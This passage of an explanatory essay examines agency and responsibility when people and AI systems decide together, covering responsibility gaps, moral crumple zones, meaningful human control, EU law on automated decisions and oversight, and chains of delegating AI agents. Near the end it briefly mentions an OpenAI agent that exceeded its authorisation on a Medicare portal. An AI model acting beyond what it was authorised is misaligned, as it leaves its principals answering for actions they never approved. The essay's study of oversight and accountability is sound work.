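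*Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) compared human and computer partners directly. Forty-six students sat in pairs, each holding a motorised arm that moved a cursor on a screen. They used the cursor to press one of two virtual buttons, heard a tone, and estimated the delay between the press and the tone. They did this alone, with each other, and with a computer. When two parties shared the cursor, it sat exactly halfway between their positions, and the motors pulled each student's hand towards it.

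Afterwards, the students rated how far they had felt they were pressing the button intentionally, from −3 to +3.

| Who moved the cursor | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The student alone | +2.57 |
| The student and another student | +0.24 |
| The student and a computer | −2.24 |

The formula for the shared cursor gave each party half the weight with either kind of partner. But the computer picked a button at random, never switched to another, and kept adjusting its own position so that the cursor went straight there. The students noticed that they had almost no influence.

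With a human partner, the average was +0.24, but most students felt either clearly in control or clearly not in control. In 15 pairs, one student reported more control than the other, and in 12 or 13 of these pairs, depending on the measure, that student's movements tended to lead. So two people with equal weights could experience the same action very differently.

On average, the time estimates were about the same whether students acted alone, with a person or with a computer, although the ratings differed by almost five points on a seven-point scale. But within the human pairs, students who felt in control showed stronger binding than those who didn't. Woolford and Suzuki think binding mainly reflects how well people can predict what their movements will lead to. In an earlier experiment they describe, however, binding was weaker with a computer partner than with a human one, even though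 participants believed the computer was human. That experiment compared shared actions with a baseline in which people did nothing, a method Woolford and Suzuki consider unreliable.

The new study provides little evidence about whether anyone felt that "we" pressed the button, because the question was about "I". A student could feel that she had lost control to her partner and still feel part of a pair. The computer was also a poor model of a modern AI agent, because the student could not influence which button it moved toward. An agent that sometimes gave way to her might produce ratings closer to those for human partners, but this experiment did not test that.

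*Rethinking personhood and agency* points out that people sometimes feel in control when they aren't, and sometimes don't feel in control when they are. It also describes research suggesting that users may feel less agency as AI systems seem more like agents, even if their actual control stays the same. A programmer who says "we fixed the bug" may therefore be describing how the work felt. Checking which of the AI agent's changes she understood and could have stopped would be a better way to find out how much control she had.

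## Who is responsible for a decision that people and AI systems made together?

Several people can each be fully responsible for a decision they made with an AI system, though in some cases nobody may be. Responsibility doesn't depend simply on how much of the work the system did. A manager who bought a lending system without testing it can be more to blame than the loan officer who signs every refusal.

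Holding a person responsible can mean expecting her to explain what she did, blaming or praising her for it, or making her pay for the damage. Payment is a separate matter because people sometimes have to pay for harm they couldn't have prevented.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that learning machines cause some harms for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible. On his account, a person is responsible for a harm only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened. With an ordinary machine, the user or the manufacturer usually meets that condition. The manual describes how the machine will behave, so the user is responsible for the results of using it, and the manufacturer is responsible if it behaves differently. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but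 the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

A machine that keeps learning while people use it has no fixed behaviour that a manual could describe. Neither the manufacturer nor the user can predict everything it will do, so for some harms neither had the knowledge and control that responsibility requires. This argument also assumes that the machine itself can't be responsible, which few people would dispute if the machine were a lift.

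In one of Matthias's examples, software in a tall office building learns by trial and error where to send the lifts. During a week-long conference, for instance, it might leave idle lifts waiting at the conference floor. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the minimum, but it couldn't have predicted this wait. A better programmer wouldn't have prevented it either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors.

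Most current language models don't learn during use, since their internal settings stay fixed between releases. But their developers still can't predict everything they will do, so the argument doesn't depend on such learning.

Whether a person is responsible depends on how much they have to foresee. Matthias says that statistics about a machine's overall performance don't help assign responsibility, because they don't rule out errors. But a driver who overtakes on a blind bend doesn't know whether she will hit anyone, and people still blame her if she does, because she knew what kind of harm she was risking. The lift's manufacturer likewise knew that some passengers might wait a very long time, and could have programmed a five-minute limit.

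Matthias can reply that the driver was reckless, whereas a manufacturer may take every reasonable precaution and still cause harm. That harm would be an accident, like one he describes himself. A NASA technician steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control, and it falls into a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute radio delay. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. If a learning machine's errors are like this, they are worrying mainly when they are frequent or serious, or when the victims get no compensation.

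### Assigning responsibility by role

One way to close the gap is to decide in advance who will answer for a machine. A ship's captain accepts responsibility for what her crew does, including things she couldn't have foreseen, and a bank could accept responsibility for its lending system on the same terms.

Similarly, the law already makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products without proof of carelessness. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends this rule to software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury, damaged property and some lost data, but not purely financial losses, so the executive couldn't use it to recover what the missed meeting cost her.

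Making a company pay also doesn't show that anyone deserves blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that people need several kinds of responsibility and that AI can weaken each of them. The table applies their categories to lending.

| Kind of responsibility | How it could be missing |
|---|---|
| Deserving blame for a wrong | The system refuses good applicants because of an error that nobody could have foreseen |
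| Explaining oneself to others | The loan officer can't tell an applicant why her score is low |
| Explaining public decisions to citizens | A state-owned bank buys its system from a private vendor and can't explain the refusals |
| Working to prevent harm | The engineers care only about accuracy and never check whom the system hurts |

Compensation would help the applicants in the first row, but the officer in the second row still couldn't explain the score. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call relying on new liability rules alone "legal solutionism". They also warn that designers and operators who can regularly avoid blame have less reason to be careful.

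These problems predate machine learning. Political theorists use the term "problem of many hands" for cases where so many people contribute to a result that it is hard to blame any of them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a partly automated car, which involves a driver, a carmaker, one or more software companies, other drivers whose data trained the system, and the agencies that set standards, manage traffic and license drivers. If List and Pettit are right that an organised group can be an agent, a company may deserve blame even when none of its employees does.

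### Sharing responsibility in full

Treating responsibility as a fixed amount that people have to divide makes the problem of many hands look worse than it is. Each of a hundred contributors would then have only about 1% of the responsibility, a negligible share.

Suppose two people push a stranger's car off a cliff, and neither could have moved it alone. Each is fully to blame, and would be even if a third person had helped them push. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman defends this view in *Sharing Responsibility* (1985). Their shares of blame can add up to more than one, as can the causal shares of two parties who must both approve a decision.

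The same can be true of a wrongly refused loan. Perhaps the vendor hid a known error, a manager ignored complaints about it, and the officer signed without reading the file. Each did something wrong, and the applicant would have received her loan if any one of them had acted properly, so each can be fully responsible for the refusal.

But each of these people acted badly. If the vendor, the manager and the officer had all taken reasonable care, adding more people to the list wouldn't identify anyone to blame. Shared responsibility is therefore a better answer to the problem of many hands than to Matthias's argument.

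### Leaving the gap open

John Danaher thinks some responsibility gaps are useful. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he considers choices in which every option wrongs someone. For example, two patients may need the only free ventilator in a hospital. Whichever patient a doctor chooses, the other has a complaint, and the doctor may feel guilty for years. If a machine makes the choice, no doctor has to live with that guilt. Danaher doesn't think this justifies every gap, since delegating such choices also has drawbacks.

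One objection is that people still make the tragic choice, only earlier. The hospital's managers have to decide whether the machine will favour younger patients, sicker patients or those who arrived first. Setting that rule is probably easier than choosing between two people in nearby beds, so the benefit Danaher describes may be real, but the managers remain responsible for the rule.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite an earlier warning by Danaher that when nobody is to blame, people may look for a scapegoat. The patient's family, for example, might blame the nurse who switched the machine on.

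### When the nearest person takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although she had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator in this way protects the technology's reputation but harms the operator.

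One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, so the autopilot stopped working and the pilots had to fly the plane without its usual protection against stalling. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. Pilots recover by pointing the nose down, but one of the junior pilots pulled it up.

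The plane's design then made his mistake harder to correct. The two pilots' control sticks didn't move together, so when one man pushed forward and the other pulled back, neither could feel the conflict. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the stall warning came back. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

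The official French report listed several causes, including the crew's training and how the plane gave them information. Airbus knew that the tubes on this type of aircraft could ice up and had begun to replace them, but this plane still had the old ones. American news coverage still concentrated on the pilots. Elish points out that the rules for approving autopilots encourage this. An autopilot counts as working properly if it hands over control with the required time left, so when a crash follows the handover, only the pilot can officially have failed. US regulations also make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much of the flying the computer does.

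The pilots made a serious mistake, and Elish accepts that they had enough information to correct it. She argues that the coverage blamed them for a failure that engineers, managers and regulators had helped to cause. The control-room operator at the Israeli dairy is a clearer example of a moral crumple zone. His colleagues held him fully responsible for ruined milk, although trusting the sensor was the right policy.

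Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered nothing. The public learned about the accidents nearly two years after the first overdose. By then investigators had found the software error, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely just after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has found the cause. She chose her cases to explain the idea, so they don't show how common these zones are.

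### Meaningful human control

Putting a person in charge can thus expose her to blame without giving her control. People who worry about autonomous weapons call instead for "meaningful human control". Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the term to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 and say it still has no agreed definition.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose one. They argue that it isn't enough for a person to be present, or even to cause the action. A soldier who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on causes the weapon to fire, but he isn't in control in any way that matters. They borrow from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people control their actions if they act in a way that responds to reasons and is their own. For a machine, this becomes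 two conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- Tracing: people can trace what the system does back to at least one person, among those who designed or use it, who understands what it can do and that she may have to answer for it.

Suppose a flood closes half the shops in a town, and the bank decides that payments missed because of the flood shouldn't count against anyone. If its lending system still lowers shopkeepers' scores for those payments, the system fails the tracking condition. It fails the tracing condition if the vendor's engineers don't know how the bank uses the scores and nobody at the bank knows what the scores can and can't predict.

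Neither condition depends on how much of the work the machine does. One bank might let its system decide every small loan, under a manager who understands the system and changes its rules after the flood. Another might have an officer decide each loan by copying a score that nobody at the bank understands. The first bank has automated more, but it comes closer to meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that high autonomy can and should go together with human control. According to *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, engineers have traditionally thought of control as a causal link between an operator and a machine, whereas the tracking condition is mainly about whether the machine's behaviour changes with the reasons and goals of the people in charge.

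Douer and Meyer appear to disagree. They assume that human control is meaningful only if the human has some causal share in the outcome, and nobody at the first bank has a causal share in the decision on an individual small loan. The disagreement arises partly because their measure covers only the person who works with the system and takes its design as given, while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also count the people who design it. The manager who rewrote the rules after the flood certainly affected who got a loan.

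A harder problem is whose reasons the system should track. *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, an interview study with physicians, notes that applying the tracking condition requires first settling which norms and values a system should follow. A lending system could perfectly track its managers' wish for profit and still treat applicants unfairly. The definition excludes such a system by requiring moral reasons, but it doesn't specify who decides which moral reasons are relevant.

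Applying the conditions to the Air France crash would also have drawn attention beyond the cockpit. The stall warning went silent as the stall got worse, so it was no longer responding to the most important fact about the flight. The pilots didn't understand what was happening, and tracing the crash to people who understood the equipment would have led to those who knew about the tubes.

### When a score counts as the decision

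Some European law depends on a simpler test, which is whether a human made the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to serious decisions that are solely automated. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by another law, or made with the person's explicit consent. If a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can give her own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

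The word "solely" suggests that a company could easily avoid the rule by having an employee sign whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023 in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to pay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender received negative information from SCHUFA and refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only a rough outline, citing trade secrets, and argued that the lenders made the decisions, not SCHUFA.

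The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. It reasoned that otherwise nobody would have to give the applicant a proper explanation, because SCHUFA could say that it had made no decision and the lender usually wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led a bank to refuse a loan. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the Court looked at real authority, not just formal authority.

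It didn't say how much reliance is too much. An officer who refuses 99% of applicants with low scores probably draws strongly on the score, and one who approves a third of them after reading their files probably doesn't, but many banks fall somewhere in between. If a bank calculates its own scores, as in the bakery example, it can't say that another company made the decision, but it can still say that its officer did. Guidelines from European data protection authorities say that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a token gesture isn't enough.

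In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make clear that a company may rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. The change would make automated lending easier to justify. Applicants could still ask for a human to intervene, but the value of doing so would depend largely on whether that person could do anything useful.

### Can people provide the oversight?

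Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is about what people must be able to do while a system is in use, however much of the work it does. It applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, which include those that assess whether individuals are creditworthy. Developers have to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Depending on the circumstances, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
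- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore or reverse its output, or decide not to use the system
- stop it safely

It doesn't require anyone to approve each decision. A separate article requires organisations using such systems to give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Commission proposed the change to Article 22 in a separate bill.

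Ben Green doubts that oversight rules work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some require officials to keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that all of them rely on abilities people mostly don't have. Experiments show that people are bad at judging how accurate an algorithm is and when to overrule it, and that explanations often don't help.

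Green thinks human oversight policies can be worse than useless, because the promise of oversight makes it easier for a government to adopt a flawed algorithm. When the algorithm then harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who failed to catch the error, making that official what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

The experiments on human-AI teams mostly support him, although people did help at tasks they were better at than the AI. Working conditions may also be partly to blame. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* lists obstacles for military operators who approve a system's actions, including too little information and too little time. An agency could fix some of this by giving each official fewer cases.

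Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm before it adopts one. The agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that any human oversight it plans would work, then submit this justification to public review and approval. For example, a benefits office could test its oversight by mixing 100 recommendations it knows are wrong into its officials' ordinary work. If they caught only 30, the office couldn't honestly present their review as a safeguard. The same test could show whether overseers under Article 14 can do more than "remain aware" of automation bias.

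### Agents that delegate to other agents

Oversight becomes harder still when AI agents hire other agents. Suppose the woman who wants to open a bakery used to work in Italy, so some of her tax records are in Italian. The bank's lending agent asks a document agent to summarise them, and the document agent hires a translation agent from a third company. Italians write 24,500 as 24.500, but the translation agent reads the figure as 24.5 euros. The bank refuses the loan because her income looks too low.

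Tomašev and colleagues set out what each link in such a chain should pass on.

| What passes | Direction | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Down the chain, with less at each link | The translation agent may read the tax records but not the rest of her file |
| Responsibility for the task | Down the chain, though the agent that delegates keeps it too | The document agent has to get the income right even if it hires a translator |
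| Accountability | Back up the chain, one link at a time | The translation agent reports to the document agent, which reports to the lending agent |

Narrowing the authority at each step in a chain of delegation limits the damage if someone tricks or takes over the last agent. Tomašev and colleagues add that an agent trusted to do a task isn't necessarily a good judge of whom else to trust with it, so it may need outside approval before passing on its permissions.

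The bank can't watch every agent in a long chain. In their scheme, the document agent checks the translation and signs a report on it, and the lending agent checks both the document agent's work and the report. The bank then has to trust that each agent checks properly, so they suggest that independent bodies certify the agents' checking methods.

Liability follows the contracts. Suppose the refusal costs the applicant £5,000 and she recovers it from the bank. The bank claims it from the company behind the lending agent, which claims it from the company behind the document agent, which claims it from the translation company. Each of the four owes the full £5,000 to the next party up the chain, a total of £20,000, though the applicant receives only £5,000. If every claim succeeds, the translation company bears the whole loss. If the translation company is bankrupt, the document company bears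 the loss, because it is liable even when its subcontractor is at fault.

Each claim needs a company or person to answer it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) suggests how to find the right one. An agent may have a principal, on whose behalf it acts, and an owner, who keeps it running and can shut it down. While the principal's authorisation is in force, the principal answers for what the agent does. If there is no principal, the owner answers. In a chain, whoever handed over the latest task may not be the principal. The document agent instructed the translation agent, but on the bank's authority. The proposal is theoretical, and it is hardest to apply when an agent exceeds its authorisation, as OpenAI's agent did on the Medicare portal, because the principal can say she never authorised the action and the owner can say the agent was working on her task.

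In a very long chain of delegation, nobody may be able to say who should answer for what. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for new authority. They also want a permanent record of who delegated what to whom.

Having agents stop to ask for approval brings back Green's problem. The loan officer might be asked to approve a translation service he has never heard of, for a document he can't read. If such requests come often, he will probably start approving them without looking. For this reason, Tomašev and colleagues want agents to interrupt people mainly when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. For routine work, it may be better to make the document company liable for the translation. The company can check the figures more easily than he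 can, and it would lose money if it didn't.
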